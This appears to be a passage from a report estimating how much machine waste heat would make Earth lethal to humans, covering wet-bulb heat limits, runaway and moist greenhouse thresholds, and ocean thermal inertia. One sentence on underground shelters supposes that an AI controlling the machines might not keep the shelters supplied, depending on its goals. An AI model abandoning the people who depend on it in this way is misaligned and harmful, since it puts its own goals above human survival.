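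In humid air at 36 to 40 °C, the volunteers' core temperature began to climb at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6 °C on average. In dry air at 44 to 51 °C, the climb began at 26 to 28 °C. In every version of the test, it began below a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C for everyone. The dry limits were lower because the hotter air transferred much more heat to the skin, and the volunteers did not sweat any faster to make up for it. The chamber had little wind, which probably lowered the limits, but sunshine would have lowered them further, and the chamber had none. The volunteers lived in Pennsylvania, and people used to a hotter climate might do better.

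These tests stopped when core temperature began to rise, so they did not show whether it would reach a dangerous level. Meade, O'Connor and colleagues followed the rise for longer in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation* (2025). They used a similar test to find a wet-bulb threshold of about 32.3 °C for 12 volunteers, then brought each of them back for two sessions of up to nine hours. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 33.7 °C, core temperature rose without levelling off, fast enough to reach the heat-stroke level of 40.2 °C within 10 hours. Rizk reports in *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance* that many volunteers could not finish this session. At about 30.9 °C, below the threshold, core temperature still rose, but so slowly that heat stroke would have taken more than a day. Core temperature therefore rises faster above the threshold, but people just below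 it are not safe indefinitely.

Some healthy young people can last several hours close to the theoretical limit. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Core temperature-dependent leukocyte and neutrophil responses during prolonged heat exposure*, had young adults do light office work at wet-bulb temperatures of 32 to 35 °C. They stopped a session if core temperature reached 39 °C or other warning signs appeared. Sessions at 32 and 33 °C lasted eight hours, and those at 34 and 35 °C lasted between 2.8 and eight hours. The study can't establish the limit of survival, because it was about immune cells and its participants had plenty to drink and short toilet breaks in a cool room.

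Laboratories can't test how much heat kills a person, so estimates come from models. Vanos and colleagues calculated the heat and humidity at which the core temperature of a woman resting in the shade would rise from 37 to 43 °C within six hours. For a young woman, the limit was a wet-bulb temperature of 34.3 °C in saturated air and 25.8 °C at 10 percent humidity. For a woman over 65, who sweats less, the limits were 34.0 and 21.9 °C. The model covers only heat stroke, but many people who die in heatwaves die of heart or kidney failure.

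Other models put the limit higher. *HomoTherm* (2026) compared four and found that three put it above 37 °C if sweating is unrestricted. Sherwood and Huber fixed the skin at 35 °C, but skin and core can both warm and settle at a higher temperature. Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, used a US Army model to find where core temperature stays around 38 °C or below during six hours of minimal activity. Their limit ranged from 34 °C at 95 percent humidity to 50 °C at 5 percent.

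Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about clothing, wind, physical effort and length of exposure. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* (2026) therefore argues that the chamber results refine the 35 °C limit rather than contradict it. For humid air, a reasonable reading is that light activity starts to overheat young adults at around 31 °C, and that several hours at 34 or 35 °C can kill even someone at rest. In very dry air the wet-bulb temperature is a poor guide, because the body may be unable to sweat fast enough.

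Real heatwaves kill people well below all of the humid limits. A study described in the University of Sydney's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026) applied a survival model to six heatwaves between 2003 and 2024. Their highest wet-bulb temperatures ranged from 24.3 °C in Phoenix to 30.9 °C in Larkana, Pakistan, but in the model all six passed the deadly level for older people in the sun. In Phoenix and Larkana, shade would not have been enough to save them, according to Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable* (2026). *The existential risk space of climate change* (2022) reports that the European heatwave of 2003 killed people at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C. Matthews and colleagues put that summer's deaths at about 72,000.

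### Four things "lethal" can mean

A claim that waste heat would be lethal could mean that exposed people would die within hours, that people could not use some land without cooling, that farming and ecosystems would collapse, or that humans would go extinct. These outcomes require very different amounts of warming, so an estimate for one can be badly wrong for another.

Matthews and colleagues estimate that between 1994 and 2023, 1.8 percent of the world's land had weather that would kill an exposed older adult within six hours. They found no land where the weather would kill a young adult that quickly.

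Without cooling, land becomes unusable when people there can't keep a steady core temperature during the worst weather. By 2023, this had happened at least once on about 21 percent of land for older adults and 2 percent for younger adults. With 2 °C of warming since pre-industrial times, those shares would rise to about 35 and 6 percent, according to Columbia Climate School's *Huge Areas May Face Possibly Fatal Heat Waves if Warming Continues* (2025). Warming of 4 °C would affect adults on about 40 percent of land and spare only the high latitudes and cooler parts of the mid-latitudes, according to a review passage quoted in European Scientist.

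These shares grow much faster than one would expect from Sherwood and Huber's figures, mainly because the limit is lower. If their calculation uses a limit of 31 °C instead of 35 °C, the most common yearly peak has to rise by only 4.5 °C to reach it, which takes 6 °C of global warming instead of 11 or 12 °C. People would still live in many of these places but would depend on cooling for part of every year.

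The collapse of farming and ecosystems is harder to tie to a temperature. Strona and Bradshaw (2018), in *Co-extinctions annihilate planetary life during extreme environmental change*, simulated 2,000 virtual Earths. They gave imaginary land species realistic temperature limits, linked them into food webs, and heated or cooled each planet until everything on it had died. When species could also die out from losing too much of their food, the effect of the temperature change was up to ten times greater than when they died out only from passing their own temperature limits. Heating was especially damaging because the plants in their data had a median upper limit of about 24 °C, compared with 35 °C for the animals. Many animals therefore starved at temperatures they could otherwise have survived, because the plants had already disappeared.

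There are good reasons to doubt that most life would die out at a firm threshold of 5 or 6 °C of warming, although people who cite this work often say it would. The results depended heavily on how much food a species could lose before it died out, which Strona and Bradshaw varied at random because nobody knows the right value. Sherwood and Huber also note that mammals lived through the Paleogene, the period that began 66 million years ago, when the planet was perhaps 10 °C warmer than today. Those mammals had far longer to adapt, though, than wildlife would have if the planet warmed within a few centuries.

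Farmers can change crops, irrigate, and move production towards the poles, so farming should be more resilient than a wild food web. But rice sets much less grain if the air is above about 35 °C while it flowers, and cattle, like people, overheat in humid air. Crop failures could easily kill more people than heat stroke, and at a lower temperature.

Humans would go extinct only if the heat, or the hunger that followed it, killed every group of people. Heat stroke alone would not come close to doing this, even at the 11 to 12 °C of warming that Sherwood and Huber considered.

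### Where people could hold out

Sherwood and Huber doubted that air conditioning could save most of humanity. Billions of people could not afford it, it would not protect outdoor workers or most livestock, and a power cut could kill. They were considering a world of ordinary wealth, but a world producing thousands of terawatts of waste heat would have enough energy for cooling. Even at a generous one kilowatt of electricity per person, cooling eight billion people would take 8 TW, about a thousandth of the power used by a 7,000 TW economy.

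Such an economy could also grow food indoors. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, so if lamps and plants turned 1 percent of the electricity into food, feeding eight billion people would take 80 TW. Both calculations assume that the people who need power can get it and that someone keeps making compressors, lamps and spare parts. If the grid failed, survivors would lose their protection from the heat.

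People could escape some of the heat without mechanical cooling by moving to high ground. In hot, humid air the wet-bulb temperature falls by roughly 3 to 4 °C for each kilometre of height, so peak wet-bulb temperatures on a plateau at 4,000 metres, in Tibet or the Andes, would be at least 12 °C lower than on the coast. Once the lowlands became deadly, the planet would have to warm by about another 16 °C before such a plateau did too, based on Sherwood and Huber's ratio of 0.75. People there would lack farmland, and they would need water, soil and crops suited to thin air, or supplies from lower ground.

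The polar regions would stay livable for longer than most places, though Siberia is a less certain refuge. In a model run that Sherwood and Huber consider equivalent to about 10 °C of warming, Siberia's yearly peak wet-bulb temperatures were higher than any in the tropics today. They were below 35 °C, but high enough to make outdoor work dangerous at times. The coast of Antarctica, where summer temperatures are now around freezing, would be mild even after 20 °C of warming. It has very little bare ground and almost no soil, and winter darkness lasts longer farther south. A settlement there would need imported food or heated, lit greenhouses.

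People can shelter from the heat underground. Several metres down, the temperature stays close to the yearly average at the surface, so a cellar in a place that averages 10 °C today would be at about 22 °C after 12 °C of warming. That is cool enough for a family to wait out a heatwave. A crowded shelter needs powered ventilation and cooling, because each person adds 100 watts of heat and the fresh air is hot and humid. It also needs food and water for as long as the heat lasts. Waste heat would last for as long as the machines ran, possibly indefinitely, so a stockpile would only delay shortages. Whether an AI in charge of those machines would keep shelters supplied depends on its goals.

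Warming of 12 °C would make most of today's inhabited land deadly at times for people without protection, and would probably cause famine, but organised groups could still survive in several places. The planet would probably have to warm by well over 20 °C for heat alone to make survival there impossible.

### From degrees to terawatts

At just under 600 TW per degree, 12 °C of warming takes about 7,100 TW, or 350 times the power people use now. The fourth-root formula, which leaves out feedbacks, gives 21,700 TW, or about 1,100 times current use. Rounded to 7,000 and 20,000 TW, these figures are the ends of the lethal power range, within which much of the land becomes unsurvivable for people without protection. The same calculations give about 3,500 and 10,500 TW, or 180 and 530 times current use, for the 6 °C of warming often quoted for ecological collapse.

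The table adds two other thresholds. The first row counts the roughly 1.4 °C the planet has already warmed, so waste heat has to add only the remaining 2.6 °C. The bracketed ranges use the IPCC's likely values for the feedback parameter.

| What happens | Further warming | Power with feedbacks | Power without feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults overheat in the worst weather on about 40% of land | 2.6 °C | 1,500 TW (1,000–2,000) | 4,500 TW |
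| Ecological collapse, on the figure often quoted | 6 °C | 3,500 TW (2,400–4,700) | 10,500 TW |
| Some regions pass a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C in a typical year | 7 °C | 4,100 TW (2,800–5,500) | 12,300 TW |
| Most places where people now live pass it | 12 °C | 7,100 TW (4,800–9,400) | 21,700 TW |

The power estimates are probably too high for the larger warmings, even with feedbacks included. If the feedback parameter shrank to an average of 0.9, 12 °C of warming would take about 5,500 TW. The lethal wet-bulb temperature is also uncertain, and each degree of error in it changes the global warming required by 1.3 °C and the power by about 800 TW. Using the chamber results near 31 °C would lower the figure for most inhabited places to about 3,500 TW. At that level, people without cooling would overheat during light activity, but many would survive by resting in the shade. Land close to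 the machines would reach these limits sooner than the average suggests.

The range in the feedback parameter could raise or lower the estimate, but all the other corrections reduce the power needed to make the outdoors deadly. An economy using 7,000 TW would therefore very likely make the outdoors deadly at times for most people where they live now. The top of the range, 20,000 TW, is too high an estimate of that threshold and is more useful as a rough marker for extinction. With feedbacks, that much heat would warm the planet by more than 30 °C, and people could not count on surviving without machines even on high plateaus or most polar land.

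## When extra heat would tip Earth into a moist or runaway greenhouse

A very humid atmosphere can radiate only a limited amount of heat to space. The warming estimates so far leave out this limit and assume that Earth can always settle at a higher temperature when it has more heat to lose. A planet that takes in more heat than the limit keeps warming until its oceans have evaporated, which planetary scientists call a runaway greenhouse. This is the closest thing in climate science to the "boiling oceans" of the AI-risk argument.

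### Why wet air limits the heat that escapes

Some of the infrared that the ground emits today goes straight to space, at wavelengths between about 8 and 12 micrometres that water vapour absorbs only weakly. Climate scientists call this band the water vapour window. Ground at 15 °C emits most strongly near 10 micrometres, in the middle of the window, so Earth readily loses more heat when the ground warms.

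Warmer air holds more water vapour, and enough vapour blocks even the atmospheric window, the band of infrared wavelengths that normally passes through it. Radiation from the ground then no longer reaches space directly. Only the upper air still radiates to space, because too little vapour lies above it to absorb the infrared.

The emitting layer stays at nearly the same temperature, however hot the ground becomes. A roughly fixed mass of vapour overhead is enough to make the air opaque, so the layer sits at about the same vapour pressure. In air that holds all the vapour it can, the vapour pressure determines the temperature. When the ocean warms, it adds vapour to the bottom of the atmosphere. This pushes the emitting layer higher, but the layer radiates hardly any more heat because its temperature barely changes.

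Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, calculated this maximum for a cloudless atmosphere of pure steam, wavelength by wavelength. The emitting layers stayed between 250 and 300 kelvins until the surface reached about 1,600 kelvins, and the heat escaping to space levelled off at 282 watts per square metre. An ideal radiator slightly below the freezing point of water would emit the same amount.

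This maximum is the radiation limit. The meteorologist George Simpson first found it in 1927 and thought it a paradox. Nakajima and colleagues explained the physics in 1992 and calculated a limit of 290 watts per square metre, using a simplified gas that absorbs all infrared wavelengths equally. James Kasting's 1988 figure of 310 was the standard for many years. Goldblatt and colleagues got a lower value mainly because they had more complete data on how water vapour absorbs infrared. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites two other calculations for pure steam, which give about 293 and 276. The true limit may be slightly below 282, since Goldblatt and colleagues assumed weaker absorption in the window than the latest measurements showed.

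With ordinary water vapour feedback, Earth still sheds more heat with each degree of warming. At the radiation limit, further warming does not increase the heat Earth sheds, so the feedback parameter λ is zero and the formula Q/λ is undefined. A runaway is often described as ordinary water vapour feedback that has gone too far, which *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) calls a misconception.

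"Boiling" is also slightly misleading, because the ocean would evaporate without boiling. The weight of the vapour would raise the air pressure, and with it the boiling point. With the ground at 100 °C, the atmosphere would contain about as much water vapour as ordinary air, and the ocean would still be liquid. It would keep evaporating until about 374 °C, above which liquid water and steam are no longer distinct.

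The planet stops warming only when it is hot enough to radiate strongly at about 4 micrometres, where water vapour also absorbs weakly. Goldblatt and Watson put that surface temperature at around 1,400 kelvins, and later calculations put it at 1,600 or 1,700. *Climates of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Biosignatures* (2026) says these figures may be several hundred kelvins too high, because the calculations treat a thick steam atmosphere as if rising air mixed it the way it mixes Earth's thin one. Even with that correction, the surface would be too hot for anything to survive.

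### The margin in terawatts

Earth absorbs 240 watts per square metre of sunlight and could radiate at most 282, which leaves a margin of 42. Over the whole planet, this is about 21,000 TW, roughly a thousand times the power people use now. The other published limits range from 276 to 310 watts per square metre, which would give margins of 18,000 to 36,000 TW.

Waste heat uses up this margin because Earth has to radiate every watt that machines release, on top of the 240 watts per square metre that it absorbs from the Sun. Extra carbon dioxide makes the ground hotter, but once the planet is back in balance it still radiates only the 240 watts per square metre. Goldblatt and Watson therefore thought it unlikely, even in principle, that greenhouse gases could cause a full runaway, but this reasoning doesn't apply to waste heat.

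The closest natural parallel to waste heat is tidal heating, in which a star's gravity repeatedly squeezes and stretches a planet and heats its interior. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) adds this internal heat to the starlight the planet absorbs and compares the total with the radiation limit. Tidal heating can push a planet over the limit even when starlight alone would not.

The 21,000 TW figure assumes that Earth keeps reflecting 30 percent of its sunlight. A hotter Earth would probably reflect less, at least at first, because it would have more water vapour, which absorbs some sunlight, and less snow and ice. Clouds matter more than either effect. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that losing all low clouds would add 25 watts per square metre, more than half the margin, while turning all land into dark ocean would add only 5.

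Goldblatt and colleagues allowed for part of this by calculating, at each surface temperature, how much more heat the planet radiates than it absorbs from the Sun. As the surface warms, this surplus rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is the most waste heat the planet could shed while staying in balance. With pre-industrial greenhouse gases, it was 24 watts per square metre, or about 12,000 TW. It fell to 18 watts per square metre (about 9,000 TW) with carbon dioxide at 936 parts per million, a high projection for 2100, and to 8 (about 4,000 TW) at 3,000 parts per million.

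Carbon dioxide therefore greatly reduces the waste heat needed for a runaway. At 30,000 parts per million, about a hundred times the pre-industrial level, the peak disappeared, so in this calculation greenhouse gases could in theory cause a runaway by themselves. The numbers are rough because the calculation represented the whole planet with a single column of air, imitated low clouds by brightening the ground, and left out the heat that high clouds trap.

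### Thresholds in three-dimensional models

Single-column models tend to put the thresholds too close to the present climate. *The runaway greenhouse radius inflation effect* (2019) describes one in which a runaway begins when sunlight is 6 percent stronger than today. Most of these models assume that the air is saturated with vapour everywhere. On Earth, moist air rises in the tropics, loses its water as rain and sinks over the subtropics as dry air. Infrared escapes easily through this dry air, so the subtropics help the planet shed heat.

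Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, included these air movements in a three-dimensional model. They brightened the Sun in steps until the model could no longer reach a balance, which happened when average sunlight passed about 375 watts per square metre, 10 percent more than today's 341. The dry subtropics radiated more than 282 watts per square metre and grew larger and drier as the planet warmed.

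Clouds, by contrast, amplified the warming. They formed higher up as the planet warmed, so their tops stayed cold and radiated little while the ground heated up. In runs that left out changes in clouds and ice, the runaway began only above 400 watts per square metre.

If the planet reflects 20 percent of its sunlight when the runaway begins, then at 375 watts per square metre of sunlight it absorbs and radiates 300 watts per square metre. Under today's Sun, the same hot planet would absorb 273, so waste heat would have to supply the other 27, or about 14,000 TW. Dry air lets the planet radiate more than 282 watts per square metre, but the margin is still smaller than 42 because the planet also absorbs more sunlight.

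Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023), in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, simulated the planet past the threshold with a newer version of the same model. The runaway began at 375 watts per square metre of sunlight with roughly today's carbon dioxide, and at 400 without any. They tested only a few widely spaced levels of sunlight, and the agreement between the two studies is weak evidence that 375 is right because both used versions of the same model.

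A different model, from the National Center for Atmospheric Research, is much more stable. Wolf and Toon (2015), in *The evolution of habitable climates under the brightening sun*, found no runaway even with 21 percent more sunlight, although the average surface temperature had passed 360 kelvins (87 °C). At about 12.5 percent more sunlight, the planet jumped to a much hotter climate. Thick, high clouds then kept that climate stable by reflecting sunlight.

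*Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) reports runs of an updated version of that model. The climate was stable at an average temperature of 36 °C with 14 percent more sunlight and at 75 °C with 20 percent more. The paper also found that simpler models generally exaggerate the warming from a brighter Sun.

Other models widen the range in both directions. Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke (2016), in *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing*, simulated a planet covered entirely by ocean, which jumped to a stable climate above 57 °C with only 3 to 5 percent more sunlight. The ocean planet in *Dependence of the onset of the runaway greenhouse effect* (2018) needed about 30 percent more sunlight for a runaway, and a nearly dry planet needed 80 percent more. In a recent simplified model, *Gen-EBM* (2026), Earth stays temperate with about 16 percent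 more sunlight but not with about 18 percent more (0.930 and 0.920 times its present distance from the Sun).

### Converting sunlight into waste heat

All these studies simulate a brighter Sun, and Earth reflects about 30 percent of any extra sunlight. It reflects none of the heat that machines release at the ground, so *Waste Heat and Habitability* adds all of the waste heat to the energy balance. One watt of waste heat therefore has about the same effect as 1.4 watts of arriving sunlight. Ten percent more sunlight would bring in about 17,000 TW, of which Earth would absorb about 12,000 TW, so 12,000 TW of waste heat would have about the same effect.

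The table converts each threshold in this way, assuming that Earth still reflects 30 percent.

| Study | What happens | Extra sunlight | Equivalent waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popp and colleagues | An ocean planet jumps to a moist greenhouse | 3–5% | 4,000–6,000 TW |
| Leconte and colleagues | A runaway begins | 10% | 12,000 TW |
| Wolf and Toon | Earth jumps to a moist greenhouse | 12.5% | 15,000 TW |
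| *Gen-EBM* | A runaway begins | 16–18% | 19,000–22,000 TW |
| Wolf and Toon | There is still no runaway | 21% | 26,000 TW |
| *Dependence of the onset of the runaway greenhouse effect* | A runaway begins on an ocean planet | 30% | 37,000 TW |

The lowest figure is probably too low for Earth. Popp and colleagues simulated a planet that had no land and no sea ice and started about 6 °C warmer than Earth, and they say Earth would need stronger forcing. They point to another version of their model, set up for Earth, that stayed stable with carbon dioxide at 4,480 parts per million and became unstable when the concentration was doubled again. These concentrations are about four and five doublings from the pre-industrial level. At the IPCC's 3.93 watts per square metre per doubling, they correspond to roughly 8,000 and 10,000 TW of waste heat.

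The high figures may be overestimates, because thick clouds can reflect extra sunlight but not waste heat. Wolf and Toon's hottest climates depend on such clouds. If the planet reflected 40 percent of its sunlight at that point, the 26,000 TW in the table would fall to 22,000 TW.

The two kinds of heat also reach the air differently. In Wolf and Toon's hot climates, the humid air absorbs so much sunlight that it becomes warmer than the air near the ground, which stops the lowest air from rising. Heat released at the ground would counteract this layering. It is hard to know whether this would raise or lower the threshold, since none of these studies added the extra heat at the ground.

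The simple margin of 21,000 TW falls within the range of model results partly by luck, because it leaves out several large effects, some of which would raise it and others lower it. A runaway greenhouse could plausibly begin at about 12,000 TW of extra heat or need more than 25,000 TW. The sudden jump to a moist greenhouse could come sooner, perhaps at 8,000 to 15,000 TW.

### What a moist greenhouse is

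A moist greenhouse is a hot but stable climate in which large amounts of water vapour reach the upper atmosphere. Unlike in a runaway greenhouse, Earth can still radiate as much heat as it takes in, so the temperature settles and most of the ocean stays liquid.

Today very little water gets that high. Rising air cools until it reaches the bottom of the stratosphere, the dry layer that starts some 10 to 15 kilometres up, and nearly all its vapour freezes out on the way. Scientists call this the cold trap. As the ground warms, the cold trap moves up into thinner air, where the same amount of vapour makes up a larger share of the air. Goldblatt and Watson calculate that raising the surface from 290 to 310 kelvins makes the stratosphere 2.7 times as humid, and raising it to 330 kelvins makes it 21 times as humid.

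Ultraviolet light splits water molecules in the upper atmosphere, and some of the hydrogen escapes to space for good. Over long enough periods, the planet loses its oceans this way. Wolf, Shields and colleagues (2017), in *Constraints on Climate and Habitability for Earth-like Exoplanets*, estimated how long this would take at different average surface temperatures:

| Average surface temperature | Time to lose the oceans |
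|---|---|
| 57 °C to just under 77 °C | Tens to hundreds of billions of years |
| 77 °C | About 8 billion years |
| 82 °C | About 1 billion years |
| 87 °C | Several hundred million years |

This loss of water is far too slow to affect whether people survive, though it matters for the history of planets such as Venus. The oceans would disappear only if waste heat kept Earth this hot for longer than animals have existed. A moist greenhouse could harm the ozone layer much sooner. Goldblatt and Watson warn that the extra water could destroy it once the average surface temperature reached about 57 °C.

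Researchers still disagree about whether Earth can have a moist greenhouse. Wolf and Toon's model produces one, as does the model used by Popp and colleagues. In Leconte and colleagues' model, the stratosphere stayed too cold and dry for a moist greenhouse, so the planet went directly into a runaway. Chaverot and colleagues got the same result ten years later. They describe the question as open and attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in how the models represent humidity and clouds high in the atmosphere.

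Studies use the term "moist greenhouse" in two ways. Some apply it to any climate that is losing water quickly, while Wolf and colleagues apply it to the hot state above 330 kelvins, even where the water would last for many billions of years. In Wolf and Toon's model, the climate jumps to this state at 12.5 percent more sunlight but starts losing significant water only at 19 percent. A threshold quoted without its definition can therefore be off by thousands of terawatts.

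### Why people would die first

Sherwood and Huber expected deadly heat in most inhabited places at roughly 12 °C of warming, which would bring Earth's average temperature to 300 kelvins (27 °C). In Wolf and colleagues' model, the moist greenhouse starts 30 °C above that. The planet would therefore pass through temperatures that kill people before reaching either kind of greenhouse.

The gap is less certain when measured in power. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's runs, the average temperature reaches 300 kelvins with 8 percent more sunlight, equivalent to about 9,900 TW of waste heat, compared with the 7,100 TW that Q/λ gives for the same warming. This difference makes it less certain that λ shrinks steadily as Earth warms. The runs also hold carbon dioxide fixed, so they may understate the warming.

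If that model is right, Earth could absorb several thousand terawatts beyond the lethal level before it jumped to a moist greenhouse. Popp and colleagues' model is more sensitive, and if it is closer to the truth, the jump could come just above the lower end of the lethal power range. People might then have little warning as power use grew towards that level, because one more increase could commit the planet to tens of degrees of further warming.

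Such a jump would also remove the cooler places where some people could otherwise survive. Haqq-Misra and Wolf scored their simulated climates for how well they would support complex life. The score rose as sunlight increased by up to 14 percent, because the ice melted and the poles became green, even though the planet then averaged 36 °C. At 20 percent more sunlight, only microbes could live on the surface. Popp and colleagues likewise found that the poles were much closer to the tropics in temperature after the jump, so Antarctica would no longer be a refuge.

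### Whether Earth could cool down again

After a change this large, switching off the machines might not be enough to cool Earth again. Whether it recovered would depend on how far the change had gone and how much carbon dioxide was in the air.

Chaverot and colleagues simulated a runaway greenhouse on an ocean planet with no carbon dioxide. The runaway began at 400 watts per square metre of sunlight, and they let it warm the planet to 369 kelvins (96 °C) before dimming the Sun. Reducing the sunlight to 375 was not enough to cool the planet, but at 350 the vapour condensed and the climate became temperate again. Today's sunlight is lower still, at about 341, so a planet like this would recover once its machines stopped producing heat.

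It is less clear that Earth would recover, because its air contains carbon dioxide. In the warming simulations, carbon dioxide lowered the runaway threshold by 25 watts per square metre. If it lowered the recovery threshold by the same amount, that threshold would be between 325 and 350 watts per square metre, and today's sunlight could be above or below it.

Popp and colleagues found that a moist greenhouse can also persist after the extra heating that caused it ends. When sunlight fell back to today's level, their simulated planet returned to a cooler climate with carbon dioxide at 354 parts per million, but stayed hot at 770. In Wolf and colleagues' model, the planet returns from a moist greenhouse to a temperate climate when the extra heat goes away. In the other models, waste heat could push the planet into the hot state, and the carbon dioxide still in the air could then keep it there.

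Recovery would be much less likely after the oceans had completely evaporated. Goldblatt and colleagues calculated that a cloudless steam atmosphere would absorb 294 watts per square metre under today's Sun, slightly more than the 282 it could radiate, so it would stay hot even without waste heat. Clouds could change this result, but they might not help the planet cool. In Chaverot and colleagues' model, the clouds on a steam planet gather on the night side, where they trap heat and reflect no sunlight.

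Earth's recovery from large asteroid impacts, the one natural example, doesn't show that it would recover now. A large enough asteroid can boil an ocean, and Goldblatt and Watson expect the steam to condense slowly afterwards. But asteroids that large struck mostly in the early solar system, when the Sun was 20 to 30 percent fainter.

A runaway would take a long time to reach this stage. In Chaverot and colleagues' simulation, the planet took more than a century to warm by 80 °C, and by then only about 15 metres of ocean had evaporated, roughly half a percent of Earth's seawater. If the machines stopped within that first century, Earth would have a fair chance of cooling, especially if carbon dioxide had stayed near today's level.

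## How fast the surface and the oceans would heat up

The warming figures so far are the temperatures at which Earth would eventually settle. Reaching them would take time because water, air and rock must absorb heat to warm up. Climate scientists call this delay thermal inertia. It determines whether people would have years or centuries between machines' power use reaching a lethal level and the heat becoming deadly.

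### Three stores of heat

Air and land hold little heat. Warming the whole atmosphere by one degree takes about 5 × 10²¹ joules. Warming the top five metres of all the land, about as deep as heat penetrates in a year, takes another 1.5 × 10²¹ joules.

The ocean takes far more heat to warm. Wind and waves keep its top 70 metres or so well mixed, and warming this layer alone by one degree takes about 10²³ joules. Warming the whole ocean by one degree takes about 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules. Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017), in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, get 5.6 × 10²⁴ by multiplying the ocean's mass, 1.35 × 10²¹ kilograms, by the 4,184 joules needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree.

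The table shows how long 7,000 TW, the low end of the lethal power range, would take to warm each heat store by one degree if no heat escaped.

| Store | Energy per degree | Time at 7,000 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Air and the top few metres of land | 7 × 10²¹ J | 11 days |
| Top 70 metres of the ocean | 10²³ J | 5 months |
| Whole ocean | 5.5 × 10²⁴ J | 25 years |

The air over the sea can't get much hotter than the water for long, because the two exchange heat. The average surface temperature therefore depends mostly on the ocean's mixed layer for the first decade or so. After that, it depends on how fast currents and mixing carry heat into the deep ocean.

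Machines that released their heat into deep water could delay warming at the surface. But warm water rises, so the heat would reach the surface sooner than the table's figure of 25 years per degree suggests.

### Response times

Suppose first that the planet has only the upper layer. Let C be the heat that warms it by one degree, Q the waste heat and λ the feedback parameter, the extra heat Earth sheds per degree of warming. The layer stores whatever heat it doesn't shed:

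C × dT/dt = Q − λT

It stops warming at T = Q/λ. Until then, the remaining gap between T and Q/λ shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, and falls to 37 percent of its starting value in a time of

τ = C/λ.

The response time is the heat capacity per square metre divided by λ. A heat capacity of 10²³ joules per degree, spread over Earth's surface, is about 2 × 10⁸ joules per square metre per degree. Dividing by a λ of 1.16 watts per square metre per degree gives 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds, or between five and six years. The same calculation for the whole ocean gives about 300 years.

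The ocean responds to heating on two timescales. *The physics of climate change* (Jeevanjee, 2018), an introduction to simple climate models, divides the ocean into an upper layer 100 metres deep and a deep layer of 2,500 metres. The upper layer loses heat to the water below as well as to space, which shortens its response time to about 6 years. The deep layer can exchange heat with space only through the upper layer, which lengthens its response time to about 600 years.

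Researchers also choose the sizes of the two layers so that the simple model reproduces the results of full climate models. *Transient climate response in a two-box energy-balance model* (Geoffroy, Saint-Martin and colleagues, 2012) does this for 12 climate models and gets response times of about 4 and 250 years. Forster and colleagues give 4.6 and 333 years as representative of newer models.

The deep layer in these fits is probably too small. In Geoffroy and colleagues' version, it stores as much heat as 1,110 metres of ocean, less than a third of the real average depth. The simulations they matched ran for about 150 years, too short for the heat to reach the bottom. *Analytical insights into the transient climate response* (Chtirkova, 2026) instead models heat spreading gradually down through 2,600 metres of water, and finds a response time of about 990 years. The two-layer fits should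 therefore be reliable for the first century or so, but may reach their final temperature too early.

### Switching on 7,000 TW at once

In the two-layer model, T is the temperature rise of the surface layer and T_d that of the deep ocean:

C × dT/dt = Q − λT − γ(T − T_d)

C_d × dT_d/dt = γ(T − T_d)

The new term, γ(T − T_d), is the heat that flows from the upper layer to the deep one, in proportion to the difference between them. Forster and colleagues also multiply it by 1.34 in the first equation, to allow for the way the pattern of warming changes how much heat escapes to space. If the waste heat starts suddenly and then stays constant, the solution is the sum of a fast and a slow part. With their representative values, and t in years, it is

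T = (Q/λ) × [0.541 × (1 − e^(−t/4.6)) + 0.459 × (1 − e^(−t/333))].

So a little over half of the warming arrives within a couple of decades, and the rest takes centuries. For 7,000 TW, Q is 13.7 watts per square metre and Q/λ is 11.8 °C. Warming of 12 °C would make most inhabited places deadly at times, and the last column of the table gives the power needed to reach it by each date.

| Time after the start | Warming from 7,000 TW | Power that gives 12 °C by then |
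|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 °C | 66,000 TW |
| 10 years | 5.8 °C | 14,000 TW |
| 100 years | 7.8 °C | 11,000 TW |
| 1,000 years | 11.6 °C | 7,300 TW |

The representative values come from models whose λ is nearer to 1 than to 1.16. Solving the equations with λ = 1.16 in every case gives 1.5, 6.4 and 8.2 °C for the first three rows, so the choice makes little difference. A smaller λ would change the first year least, because very little of the heat has escaped by then.

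An economy that reached 7,000 TW and stayed there would cause severe warming within a decade, but the warming would take centuries to approach 12 °C. After about two to four decades, when the average temperature had risen by 7 °C, some regions would start to exceed a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C in typical years. For the heat to kill people on most inhabited land within ten years, the economy would have to use about twice as much power, 14,000 TW, which could also start a runaway greenhouse.

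Thermal inertia has much less effect on how fast the surface cools afterwards. If the machines stopped after a century at 7,000 TW, the upper layer would lose most of its added heat within two decades. The deep layer, by then about 3 °C warmer, would keep the surface about 1.4 °C above its original temperature, and this remaining warming would fade over several centuries. This assumes that the planet had not already tipped into a hotter climate.

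### Why land warms faster

Land heats up faster than the sea because heat from sunlight and warm air reaches only its top few metres, while the sea mixes heat through a much deeper layer. Land would still have warmed more than the oceans even after the oceans had finished warming. In *Radiative and dynamical controls on the land-ocean warming contrast in climate models*, Giani, Fiore and colleagues (2026) calculated the final warming in 22 models after carbon dioxide quadrupled. Land warmed 1.4 times as much as the ocean on average, and between 1.23 and 1.6 times as much in individual models.

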